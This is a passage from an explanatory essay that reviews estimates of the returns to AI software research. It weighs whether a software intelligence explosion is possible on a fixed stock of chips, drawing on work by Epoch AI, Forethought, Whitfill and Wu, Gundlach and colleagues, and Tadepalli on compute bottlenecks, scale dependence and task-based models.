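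Only the interval for SAT solvers, 1.28 to 6.90, is entirely above one, and it rests on the weakest data. Erdil and colleagues derived the two-year doubling time by combining the usual doubling time for hardware with a remark in a paper on SAT solvers that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. Their interval doesn't include the uncertainty in that step.

Two of the four figures also measure the wrong kind of efficiency for the feedback loop. The number of AI researchers that fixed chips can run depends on the computing power needed to run a finished model. The vision figure concerns the computing power needed to train a model, and the reinforcement learning figure concerns how much experience a program needs to learn. These kinds of efficiency may well improve together, but not necessarily at the same rate.

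Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* draws on a 2025 update of this work. The update measured effort by the number of published papers and added language models, for which it estimated an r of 1.89 (90 per cent interval 1.07 to 3.21). Its estimate for computer vision fell from 1.44 to 1.26 (interval 0.73 to 2.09).

Analysts disagree about which field deserves the most weight. Epoch AI, where Erdil and colleagues did their work, gave the most weight to chess in 2024 because its records are by far the best, and interpreted the result as weak evidence against a runaway acceleration. Eth and Davidson consider chess less relevant to leading AI systems than image recognition, which has poorer data. This choice determines whether the central estimate is above or below one.

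### From image recognition to AI research as a whole

Eth and Davidson start from the computer vision figure and add an estimate for algorithms in general. In a broad survey of algorithm families, the median family became 28 per cent more efficient each year on large problems. Programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States, a crude measure of effort, grew by about 7 per cent a year, which gives an r of 4. They advise treating that result with great caution. They also argue that the measurements leave out new capabilities and improvements made after a model's main training run, each of which might as much as double r. Overall, they estimate that r is between about 1 and 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 if the stock of chips stays fixed.

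A follow-up analysis, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), sets out the same reasoning as a series of explicit adjustments, starting from an r of 1.4 for computer vision and ending at 1.2.

Two of the adjustments raise r. The first accounts for more efficient training, which lets a developer train a more capable model on the same chips. Forethought estimates how many doublings in the number of AI researchers would be worth as much as one doubling of training efficiency. Small machine learning experiments suggest 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Forethought uses 2, which raises r from 1.4 to 2.8. The second adjustment accounts for post-training improvements, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools or work through a task in stages). The vision data do not include these, so Forethought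 multiplies r by 1.45, which brings it to about 4.

The other three adjustments lower r. Vision researchers had more computing power for experiments every year, which an automated research force on fixed chips would not have, so Forethought reduces r from 4 to 3. Those researchers could also pick the easy improvements available at each new scale of hardware. OpenAI removed this effect by measuring progress at a fixed level of performance, and found a doubling time of 16 months instead of 9. Multiplying by 9/16 lowers r to 1.7. Finally, returns probably worsen as software approaches its limits. Forethought assumes that about ten tenfold improvements remain, that r falls by the same amount with each until it reaches zero, and that about three of them will happen by 2030. This lowers r by another 0.5, to 1.2.

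Forethought sets the bounds on r at a third and three times the central estimate, or 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60 per cent chance that r is above one. It chose these bounds by judging how wrong the chain might be, not by statistical calculation.

The upward adjustments multiply r by almost three and the downward ones divide it by more than three, so a modest change to any of them can move the result across the threshold. Forethought gives more weight to the machine learning experiments than to the studies of human productivity. If it had used the experiments' figure of 1.7 and kept every other step the same, the final estimate would have been about 1.0. The step from 3 to 1.7 is also uncertain. The OpenAI measurement stops in 2019 and the vision figure runs to 2022, so some of the gap between them may reflect different years or methods rather than the scale of hardware.

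Forethought also estimates r using only the cost of running a model, leaving out gains in capability. Training gains carry over only partly to running costs, which lowers the estimate from 1.4 to about 1. Methods such as distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one) and storing numbers at lower precision raise it to between 1 and 2. This range omits the three downward adjustments, which would reduce it to between about 0.3 and 0.6 if applied in the same proportions. The case for an r above 1 with a fixed supply of chips therefore depends heavily on how much extra research a more capable model can do.

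Forethought defines effort differently from the other estimates, which affects comparisons. It counts only cognitive labour as effort, holds computing power for experiments constant, and credits labour and computing power with half of progress each. Its central values of λ and β are 0.6 and 0.25, so λ/β is 2.4. The published figure of 1.2 is half of that because better software increases only cognitive labour.

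The table brings the estimates together. The intervals cover 90 per cent of the probability unless the table gives another basis.

| Source | Field | Measure of effort | Method | r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess engine, 2013–2024 | Tests per day | Fit to 255 data points | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Same | Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Publishing authors | Bayesian, one growth rate | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
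| Same | Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Publishing authors | Bayesian, one growth rate | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Same | SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | Publishing authors | Bayesian, one growth rate | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Same | Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Publishing authors | Bayesian, one growth rate | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| 2025 update | Language models | Published papers | Bayesian, one growth rate | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
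| 2025 update | Computer vision | Published papers | Bayesian, one growth rate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software overall | Mostly headcounts | Judgement across fields | – | 1–4 (judged range) |
| Forethought | AI software, chips fixed | Vision researchers | Adjusted from 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 (judged range) |

The table's nine rows are less independent than they look. Four rest wholly or largely on computer vision, and three of those start from the same nine-month doubling time, so an error in that figure would skew all three in the same direction.

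### How fast AI software improves

For a given measure of effort, r rises in proportion to the growth rate of efficiency, and estimates of that rate vary widely. The usual figure for language models comes from an Epoch AI study covering 2012 to 2023. Eth and Davidson report that the study found training efficiency doubling every 8 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. This is nearly a threefold gain each year, with a range of about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Eth and Davidson use a doubling time of 6 months, or fourfold a year, partly because the study leaves out post-training. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a 700-fold gain between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

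Epoch AI's newsletter essay gives a far higher best guess for the annual gain, about tenfold once post-training is included, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. The essay describes this as an informal judgement that might change from one day to the next.

The next table shows r for different combinations. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year after it released ChatGPT in late 2022. Total research effort grew roughly threefold a year if it includes computing power, which grew faster than staff.

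| Yearly gain in efficiency | r if effort grows 2.3-fold a year | r if effort grows 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3-fold | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 10-fold | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 50-fold | 4.7 | 3.6 |

If both staff and computing power are counted, the threefold gain would put r almost exactly at the threshold. The tenfold gain would put r at 2.1, which implies a strong acceleration under the simple model. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates an efficiency return of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and finds that the pace of efficiency gains contributes more to the uncertainty than any other input.

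The estimates differ so much because few models have usable data. An analyst needs a model's training compute, release date and score on some test of ability. Companies often keep training compute secret, and leading models soon reach the top score on most tests, so few tests cover more than a short period. Epoch AI describes two ways to work with the remaining data.

One way to estimate the rate of software progress is to choose a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less and less computing power, and fit a line through them. Each line rests on only a handful of models, so the slopes are very noisy, and a few imply gains of 30,000-fold a year. Another way is to fit a statistical model that relates ability to computing power and time. This uses more of the data but depends on assumptions about how progress works. One such study assumed that every developer had equally good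 software at any given date, which is clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that relaxing this assumption could cut the estimated growth rate, and therefore r, by a factor of up to nine. Across all the estimates for pre-training, a model's first and usually longest training phase, the error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

Direct comparisons suggest that a gain of several-fold a year is at least realistic. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. From that gap, Epoch AI estimates a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. But developers can tune models for popular tests without improving them as much at other work, in which case estimates based on test scores overstate progress.

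Estimated returns also depend on the task measured. Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI measurements in which training efficiency doubled every 16 months for image recognition, every 4 months for the board game Go and every 25 days for the video game Dota. The Go and Dota figures cover shorter periods and come from rougher analyses. Even within image recognition, using OpenAI's 16-month doubling time instead of the nine-month one would lower r from 1.4 to 0.8.

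### What the counts of effort leave out

Research effort, the denominator of r, is also hard to measure, and some errors raise r while others lower it. Counts of authors or papers treat all researchers as equal and miss people who train models inside companies without publishing. They also leave out the computing power researchers use to test their ideas. If effort grew faster than the number of researchers, using headcount overestimates r.

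The OpenAI figures show roughly how large this error is. The company's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year, while its staff grew 2.3-fold. One way to combine the two is to weight each growth rate by that input's share of the research budget, which was probably about two-thirds for computing power. Effort then grew a little over threefold a year, and with a threefold gain in efficiency, r falls from 1.3 to just under one. This weighting does not address the separate problem of whether past gains also depended on training ever larger models.

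Measures of research effort also leave out spending on data. Epoch AI argues that better training data may account for most of the measured gains, through careful filtering and synthetic data, which AI models generate for other models to learn from. Leading developers now spend billions of dollars a year on data and training environments. If those purchases produce much of the gain in efficiency, the people and computers behind them should be counted as research effort. A similar issue arises with distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. DistilBERT, a small language model from before the current boom, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the larger BERT and needed about 3 per cent of its training compute. That looks like a gain of more than thirtyfold, but it leaves out the compute needed to train BERT first.

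Knowledge from outside the measured group biases r the other way, downward. Computer vision researchers popularized residual connections, which let information skip some of a network's layers, and language models rely on them. A count of language researchers leaves those people out, and a count of OpenAI's staff leaves out every university and rival company whose results OpenAI has used. The outside world's research effort has probably grown more slowly than that of a young, fast-growing company, so including it would lower the growth rate of effort and raise r. Erdil and colleagues note that in a new field, a narrow count starts near zero and grows very quickly while a broad one grows slowly, and that there is often no principled way to choose between them.

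The right measure of research effort should help to predict progress, so ideally the data would settle which measure to use. In chess, a statistical test rejects the possibility that the number of tests had no effect on progress (p = 0.004). For the US economy, using the data behind the figure of 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues, the same statistical test can't reject the possibility that research effort had no effect (p = 0.13). Research effort and productivity both rose so smoothly that their correlation is 0.97. For separating λ from β, the 66 yearly observations provide only about as much information as three independent ones. The test isn't possible with a single growth rate per field, as in computer vision and language models.

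The fitted values also show that one growth rate is too little data to estimate λ and β separately. In the four fields with a single observation, the median estimates of λ run from 1.3 to 2.1. Taken literally, these estimates mean that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress, although duplicated work should keep λ at or below one. Erdil and colleagues still get usable ranges for r, because many pairs of λ and β give the same quotient. But λ determines how sharply the pace changes once r is above or below one, so these estimates provide almost no information about how sudden an acceleration would be.

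Analysts handle post-training inconsistently. Most measured growth rates leave out at least part of it, which makes r too low. Eth and Davidson add a correction for this, as does Forethought. But the tenfold guess already includes post-training, so correcting an r based on that guess would count the same gains twice. The correction for new capabilities could also double-count gains if they were measured with test scores that already reflect those capabilities. Adding post-training gains to the numerator also requires adding the researchers and computing power used for post-training to the denominator, and public data on post-training compute are too sparse to show how fast it has grown.

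### Using the model beyond its normal range

The 2025 update also raises an objection to its own estimates that better data would not remove. Jones devised his equation for whole economies, in which the number of researchers and the level of productivity grow by a few per cent a year. In a software intelligence explosion, research effort would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. Even if the equation fits slow growth reasonably well, it may fail badly at that speed.

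According to the equation, as long as λ is above zero, enough researchers can produce any amount of progress in any length of time. If λ were 0.5, a million times as many researchers would immediately make progress a thousand times as fast. In practice, some experiments take weeks no matter how many researchers there are, and people only think of some ideas after earlier ones have worked. The equation could therefore greatly overstate the first effects of automation even if the estimate of r is right.

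Forethought's scenario replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in research labour. Growth rates for computer vision imply that its number of authors rose roughly 600-fold between 2012 and 2022, so an increase of this size is not far outside the data. But the vision researchers arrived over ten years and could build on one another's results, whereas the AI researchers would all start at once.

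## Would the ratio stay as high if computing power stopped growing?

A software intelligence explosion would run on a fixed stock of chips, but the estimates of r for AI come from a period when researchers' computing power grew every year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the training budgets of leading models grew 4.2-fold a year. If some of the measured efficiency gains depended on that growth, r would be lower without it.

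The ratio could depend on growth in computing power because of how models are trained or how ideas are tested. A new training method may save far more computing power in a large run than in a small one, so efficiency appears to rise whenever runs get larger. Researchers also need chips to find out which ideas work, so adding AI researchers without adding chips for experiments may bring smaller and smaller gains.

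### Methods that pay off more at larger scale

The study behind the commonly cited eight-month doubling time for language models implies that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To try to account for that gain, Gundlach and colleagues trained small versions of a modern transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, and swapped individual components for older alternatives. They measured the value of each newer component by how much more computing power the model needed without it to reach the same prediction error.

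No single component cut the compute needed by as much as a factor of four, and most cut it by much less. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects of four improvements predicted a 3.4-fold saving, but reversing all four at once raised the compute needed by only a factor of 1.3. Even after adding published estimates for methods that are hard to test in small models, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

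They found much of the missing progress when they varied the size of the models. They compared transformers of up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) with LSTMs, an older design that transformers displaced. An LSTM needed about 6 times as much computing power as a transformer to reach a fairly high prediction error, and 26 times as much to reach a lower error, which takes more computing power with either design.

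The gap widens because the transformer improves faster than the LSTM as training compute grows. Part of the prediction error is unavoidable, since no model can predict text perfectly. In the fitted curves, the rest is proportional to C^−0.093 for the transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is training compute. To match a transformer trained with C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, which makes it about 2.4 times larger with every tenfold increase in training compute. The advantage from later refinements of the transformer showed almost no growth with compute.

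A change in how developers divide their computing power also helped more at larger scales. Influential advice from 2020 was to use most of any extra compute for a larger model and relatively little for more training text. A 2022 study, usually called Chinchilla after the model it produced, found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that switching to the newer rule reduces the compute needed by nearly a factor of ten at the scale of recent leading models, but by almost nothing at some smaller scales.

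The first version of their paper attributes a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 to the innovations they could identify. Two scale-dependent changes, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, account for about 2,700-fold of it, or 11.4 of the 12.8 doublings. Everything else contributed about 2.6-fold.

These totals are extrapolated from experiments that used roughly 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per training run, while leading models use around a billion times as many. A revised version of the paper lowers the total to 3,360-fold. Changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction gives totals from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold, even if the curves still have to match the measured error at 10¹⁶ operations. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for most of the measured gain in every version, so how the gain divides among innovations is more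 certain than the total. Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the training data, and better data may explain part of the difference between their total and 22,000.

Cunningham and colleagues summarise the result as algorithmic progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the scale of leading models. If research effort tripled each year, r would be about 0.4 when measured at small scale, half the value of about 0.8 at the scale of leading models.

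### What freezing the chips would change

The small-scale figure understates the rate of progress on today's chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the first version of the Gundlach paper to compare the effect of the same discoveries, made between 2017 and 2025, at two scales. At the scale of leading models in 2025, the discoveries cut the computation needed for training 21,400-fold. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, they would have cut it only 155-fold. These reductions correspond to efficiency doubling about every 7 months and every 13 months, respectively.

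If companies stopped adding computing power now, they would still be working at a large scale, where a good discovery is very valuable. But their existing discoveries would stop growing in value. The transformer gave about a 91-fold gain at the scale of its introduction in 2017, by Forethought's account, and the gain increased each time training runs grew. Companies would also lose access to methods that only start to help at larger scales.

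Gundlach and colleagues show how easily the growth in value can be mistaken for new research. Suppose nobody discovers anything new, and a company keeps training one fixed design with more computing power every year. The design is a mixture-of-experts transformer, which activates only part of its network for each piece of text. Its efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, but doesn't grow at all when compared with an ordinary transformer, assuming that mixture-of-experts always halves the computing power needed.

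Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in an appendix. The usual model multiplies algorithmic efficiency, A, by training compute, T, to get capability, C. They replace it with:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Better algorithms raise capability only while A is below T. Beyond that point, the company lacks the computing power to exploit better algorithms, and capability stays at T² until T rises. The units in this example are arbitrary.

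| Algorithms (A) | Training compute (T) | Capability if C = A × T | Capability if C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 400 |

In the third row, automated researchers have improved the algorithms a hundredfold and gained nothing. In the fourth, the company doubles its training compute and capability quadruples. An analyst who estimated algorithmic efficiency by dividing capability by compute would get 10 in the third row and 20 in the fourth, and conclude that efficiency had doubled, although the algorithms had not changed.

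If AI research worked like this, r could be well above one while A was below T, but the acceleration would stop once A reached T. Past data would show little sign of this, because rapid growth in T kept raising the limit. However, the model is deliberately extreme. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer helps at every scale they tested, so the real limit is more gradual than the one in the table.

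Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that the causation may run the other way. Developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected to have more chips each year. They had little reason to look for methods that needed far more chips than anyone owned, or to perfect methods for a scale they would soon leave behind. If research follows the available hardware, researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for ways to improve results on those chips, and they could find more than past progress at fixed scale suggests.

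Forethought concludes that scale dependence could raise or lower the expected rate of progress on fixed chips. Scale dependence lowers the rate that past data imply, but it also makes past data a less reliable guide to future progress. If each scale has its own supply of possible improvements, the supply at the scale where computing power stops growing might be much richer or poorer than at earlier scales. If so, r would depend partly on when growth stopped, and a company that stopped adding chips soon after a large expansion would have the most unexplored methods to try.

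The evidence so far also covers only pre-training. Forethought thinks that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which produced much of the recent improvement in reasoning, probably depends on scale too. A model has to solve a problem some of the time before training can reinforce its successes, so the method works badly or not at all in small models. But no one has measured how its savings vary with computing power. Mixture-of-experts designs may also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues credit them with a constant twofold saving, but other studies that Forethought cites estimate savings of 7-fold and 20-fold that grow with the size of the training run.

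### How a shortage of experiments limits extra researchers

Scale dependence concerns what a discovery is worth once someone has made it. Experimental compute affects how quickly researchers make discoveries at all. The standard way to model this splits research effort into experimental compute, K, and research labour, L, which includes AI systems as well as people:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\rho} + (1-\gamma)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

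F replaces research effort in the Jones equation. The weight γ (gamma) sets the importance of compute relative to labour, and the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily each can replace the other. When σ is above one, labour can eventually do almost all of the research. When σ is below one, ρ is negative and the scarce input limits F.

If the two inputs have equal weights and both start at 1, and ρ is −0.4 (a σ of about 0.7), then F starts at 1. As L grows without limit and computing power stays fixed, L to the power −0.4 shrinks towards zero. F then approaches 0.5 to the power −2.5, or about 5.7, so infinitely many AI researchers would make research about six times as fast.

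The next table shows how much research speeds up when labour grows but experimental compute does not. It assumes equal weights and no duplication (λ = 1).

| Increase in research labour | σ ≈ 0.7 | σ = 1 | σ ≈ 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10-fold | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100-fold | 3.9 | 10 | 35 |
| 1,000-fold | 4.9 | 32 | 330 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 5.6 | 1,000 | about 320,000 |
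| No limit | 5.7 | No limit | No limit |

If σ is 0.7, the first hundredfold increase in labour gives most of the possible benefit. Duplicated work lowers the ceiling further, to about 2.4 if λ is 0.5.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions for acceleration when the supply of chips is fixed. If σ is above one, r must exceed one, as in the simple model. If σ equals one, only the share of effort that comes from labour compounds, and r must exceed 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on compute. If compute and labour have equal weights, the threshold is 2. Forethought's final estimate of 1.2 already includes this adjustment. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who made the 2025 update of the software estimates, put the weight on compute at about two-thirds, which raises the threshold to 3. Their central estimates of r for language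 models and computer vision are well below that.

If σ is below one, research effort stops growing, and no positive value of r is enough to keep progress accelerating. That would require a negative β, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a constant team of human researchers would then already produce an explosion.

A ceiling on research speed still allows a burst of progress. Suppose unlimited AI labour arrives at once, with σ at 0.7, λ at 1 and β at 0.5. Research speeds up 5.7-fold, and each doubling of efficiency then slows it by a factor of 1.41. The pace returns to its starting level after five doublings, by which point efficiency has risen 32-fold.

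### Opposite answers from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of AI companies. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each observation, they estimated the company's headcount, its average wage, the price of computing power and the amount used for research.

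Their method relies on prices. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by buying much more compute per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly change the mix. σ is the percentage change in compute per employee for each one per cent change in the relative price. The estimate was 2.58, which means the two inputs are good substitutes and a software intelligence explosion remains possible.

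Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is research compute divided by the compute used to train its models. Their reason was that if researchers have to test ideas at close to full size, a given amount of computing power allows fewer useful tests as leading models grow. With this measure, they estimated a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

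The two estimates disagree because they use different prices for an experiment, not because of sampling error. They fall on opposite sides of one, each more than two standard errors away, even using the larger of the two standard errors that Whitfill and Wu report for each. In both versions, the companies spent a falling share of their research money on wages. One version uses the price of raw compute, which fell relative to wages, so the companies were moving towards the cheaper input, as they would if the two were substitutes. The other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose relative to wages because training runs grew so fast. In that version, the companies spent an increasing share on the input whose price was rising, which suggests that they could not do without it.

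Neither version is clearly right. The version with raw compute uses better data, but adding the size of training runs to the regression changed the answer, which should not have happened if that version were correct. The version with near-frontier experiments has a serious data problem. No company publishes its research compute for every year, so Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. That makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. Once the regression controls for training compute, the only thing left to explain is the number of employees, which includes sales and operations staff.

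Whether the one-third ratio is accurate matters less than whether it stayed constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs, though this estimate may define research differently from the one-third ratio. If the ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, σ would not change. But if companies shifted compute towards or away from experiments over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

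Whitfill and Wu also warn that prices and purchases may influence each other, and that a few years of data from four companies cannot support a firm conclusion. In their later paper with Cunningham and colleagues, they call their earlier findings inconclusive.

### Could AI researchers do more with the same chips?

A company with a fixed number of chips could give experiments a larger share of them, but not by much. If experiments already use 90 per cent of research and development compute, ending all final training runs would increase experiments by only about a ninth. For a larger increase, the company would have to take chips from serving customers or from running its AI researchers. Efficiency gains would help, since the same number of AI researchers would need fewer chips each year, but the transfer can happen only once.

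AI researchers could instead run smaller experiments. Whitfill and Wu give the example of a company that can predict full-scale results from runs a thousandth of the size, and so can run a thousand useful experiments with the compute needed for one full-scale run. A fixed saving like this raises the limit but doesn't remove it. If every experiment yielded ten times as much information, the limit in the example with σ at 0.7 would rise from 5.7 to 57. The limit disappears only if AI researchers keep increasing how much they learn per unit of compute as fast as their own numbers grow.

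Small tests can be misleading. Later researchers traced the error in the 2020 advice on dividing compute between model size and training text partly to the small models in the original experiments. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the error reduced compute efficiency by nearly a factor of ten at frontier scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was also only about sixfold in the smallest comparison, so a researcher who tested one small model would have badly underestimated the advantage at larger scales.

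The same work contains some of the best evidence that small experiments can succeed. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's steeper improvement in models with at most 29 million parameters, and their final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors of a type released in 2017. They tested models of several sizes and fitted a line through the results. The line was too imprecise to estimate the eventual advantage to within a factor of ten, but a company choosing between two designs mainly needs to know which one improves faster. This approach fails for methods that show no benefit below a certain size, which may include reinforcement learning on checkable problems.

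Choosing experiments better would also save compute. An AI system that had read every past result and had unlimited time to think might discard most bad ideas before anyone tested them. This is the clearest way for labour to replace compute, and human researchers already do it when they design a trial carefully. It reduces failed tests, but the ideas that survive still have to be tested. If one run in ten currently succeeds, perfect judgement would make experimental compute at most ten times as productive, unless the AI systems also came up with more valuable ideas.

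Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments as well as for finished models. If every doubling of efficiency halved the compute an experiment needs, AI labour and the number of experiments would both double. Research effort would then double too, whatever the value of σ, and the threshold would again be r = 1. Whitfill and Wu object that the company also puts the efficiency gain into its next leading model. A trial at the full scale of that model takes as much compute as before, so the number of near-frontier experiments does not change.

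The two arguments are the ends of a range. Suppose σ is below one, and each doubling of efficiency multiplies the number of useful experiments by 2 to the power s, where s lies between zero and one. In the long run, research effort grows only as fast as experiments do, and the condition for acceleration becomes:

$$s \times r > 1$$

Eth and Davidson's argument corresponds to an s close to one, and Whitfill and Wu's to an s of zero. If each doubling of efficiency allowed 50% more experiments, s would be about 0.58, and r would have to exceed 1.7. No one has measured s. With a fixed stock of chips, it should at least be higher than it was in the past, because training runs would stop growing and researchers would no longer have to extrapolate to ever larger scales.

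Economists' estimates of σ for ordinary production generally suggest a bottleneck. One range cited in this debate, for substitution between labour and capital, is 0.45 to 0.87. With equal weights, those values would cap the speed-up from unlimited AI labour at between 1.8-fold and about 100-fold, which is too wide to tell us much about the size of the first burst. The estimates also may not apply to AI research. A factory uses machines to make a product it already knows how to make, whereas a researcher uses chips to gain information and can redesign the experiment when chips are scarce. And the companies and industries in such data never faced a thousandfold increase in labour with no new equipment. These doubts weaken the case for a σ below one, but they aren't evidence that it is above one.

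### Experiments on labour and compute

Since the historical data support both answers, Ho and Whitfill argue for experiments. They propose that a laboratory assign computing budgets to researchers at random and compare how much each group improves its algorithms. If groups with little compute did nearly as well as the others, a fixed stock of chips would be a weak constraint. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs keep working in large ones, and training models on different datasets to see how much of the measured progress in software comes from better data. Very few organisations have the computing budget to run such tests at frontier scale.

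Cunningham and colleagues want companies to vary labour as well, by giving teams random amounts of both labour and compute. They admit this would be expensive and suggest using AI labour instead of human labour to reduce the cost. The cheapest option they list is to survey research managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

A survey about doubling would show the relative importance of the two inputs, but very little about σ. In the table above, doubling labour alone speeds up research 1.4-fold, 1.4-fold and 1.5-fold in the three cases, differences too small for a manager to judge. A hundredfold increase speeds it up 4-fold, 10-fold and 35-fold, which are easy to tell apart. No company could hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but it could run a hundred times as many AI agents for one team and leave the team's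 experimental compute unchanged. The result would be hard to interpret as long as people still did part of the work, because the team might be held back by a shortage of human attention rather than of chips.

The scaling runs by Gundlach and colleagues are close to one of Ho and Whitfill's proposals, but they used a tiny fraction of frontier scale. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues were still asking AI companies for randomised trials of labour and compute.

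## What happens to the ratio while people still do some of the research?

The simple model counts AI labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers always equal one excellent researcher. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Similarly, more copies of an AI system can check more code or try more settings for a training run, but if none of them can tell which question is worth studying, a million copies may do little better than a thousand.

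This matters most while people still do part of the research, because companies will probably keep people longest on the parts where AI helps least. A model of this period has to include both which tasks AI can do and how much AI labour there is.

### When the remaining tasks set the pace

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) models an economy as a set of tasks, with machines doing some and people doing the rest. It assumes that the tasks are complements, meaning that plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. A laboratory that writes code a thousand times faster still needs someone to decide what to test, and it finishes projects only as fast as people make those decisions. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is therefore below one, although here it describes substitution between tasks, not between labour and experimental compute.

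In 1967, the economist William Baumol described how sectors whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slow-improving sectors, including many services, take up more of it. Growth then depends increasingly on work that is essential but hard to improve. Aghion and colleagues argue that the same effect can prevent explosive growth when AI automates research.

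In their model, automation also has two opposite effects. It spreads a fixed stock of machines over more tasks, but it concentrates people on fewer, so each remaining human task gets more labour. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, the economy can settle into steady exponential growth instead of accelerating, even as the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero.

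### Capability and efficiency in Tadepalli's model

Tadepalli applies this approach to AI research, with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of inference compute for running AI researchers. Better AI technology adds to research in two ways:

- Capability, α (alpha), is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- Efficiency is the research output that one unit of inference compute produces on those tasks. Multiplied by the stock of inference compute, it gives the total supply of AI labour, X, measured in human researchers.

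The company divides people and AI systems among the tasks so as to get the most research, and the result takes the place of research effort in the Jones equation. Two limits apply. With L human researchers, research can never exceed the total labour available, L + X. It also cannot exceed a ceiling set by the tasks that only people can do, however much AI labour the company has:

$$\text{human ceiling} = \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

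The ceiling rises as AI takes over more tasks, because the same people can concentrate on fewer of them. The next table shows the model's results with σ at 0.61, Tadepalli's central value. Amounts of research are given as multiples of what the human staff would do alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
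| 90% | 11 | 68 | 210 | 370 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 960 | about 130,000 |

In the top row, people are the constraint, so extra AI labour soon adds almost nothing. Raising capability from 90 to 99 per cent adds nothing in the first column, where AI labour is the constraint. The company has too little of it to cover the extra tasks, so some people have to keep doing work that AI could do.

Both limits rise as AI improves, and each has its own returns ratio. Tadepalli uses A for the general level of AI technology, not for algorithmic efficiency alone. If a 1 per cent rise in A increases efficiency by η (eta) per cent and shrinks the share of tasks left to people by μ (mu) per cent, then:

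$$r_E = \frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta}, \qquad r_C = \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta}$$

The efficiency returns, r_E, are the familiar returns ratio applied to the cost of running AI systems. They are the number of times AI labour doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. The capability returns, r_C, are the number of times the human ceiling doubles for the same effort. In the long run, research grows only as fast as the slower-growing of AI labour and the human ceiling, so progress keeps accelerating only if both ratios exceed one.

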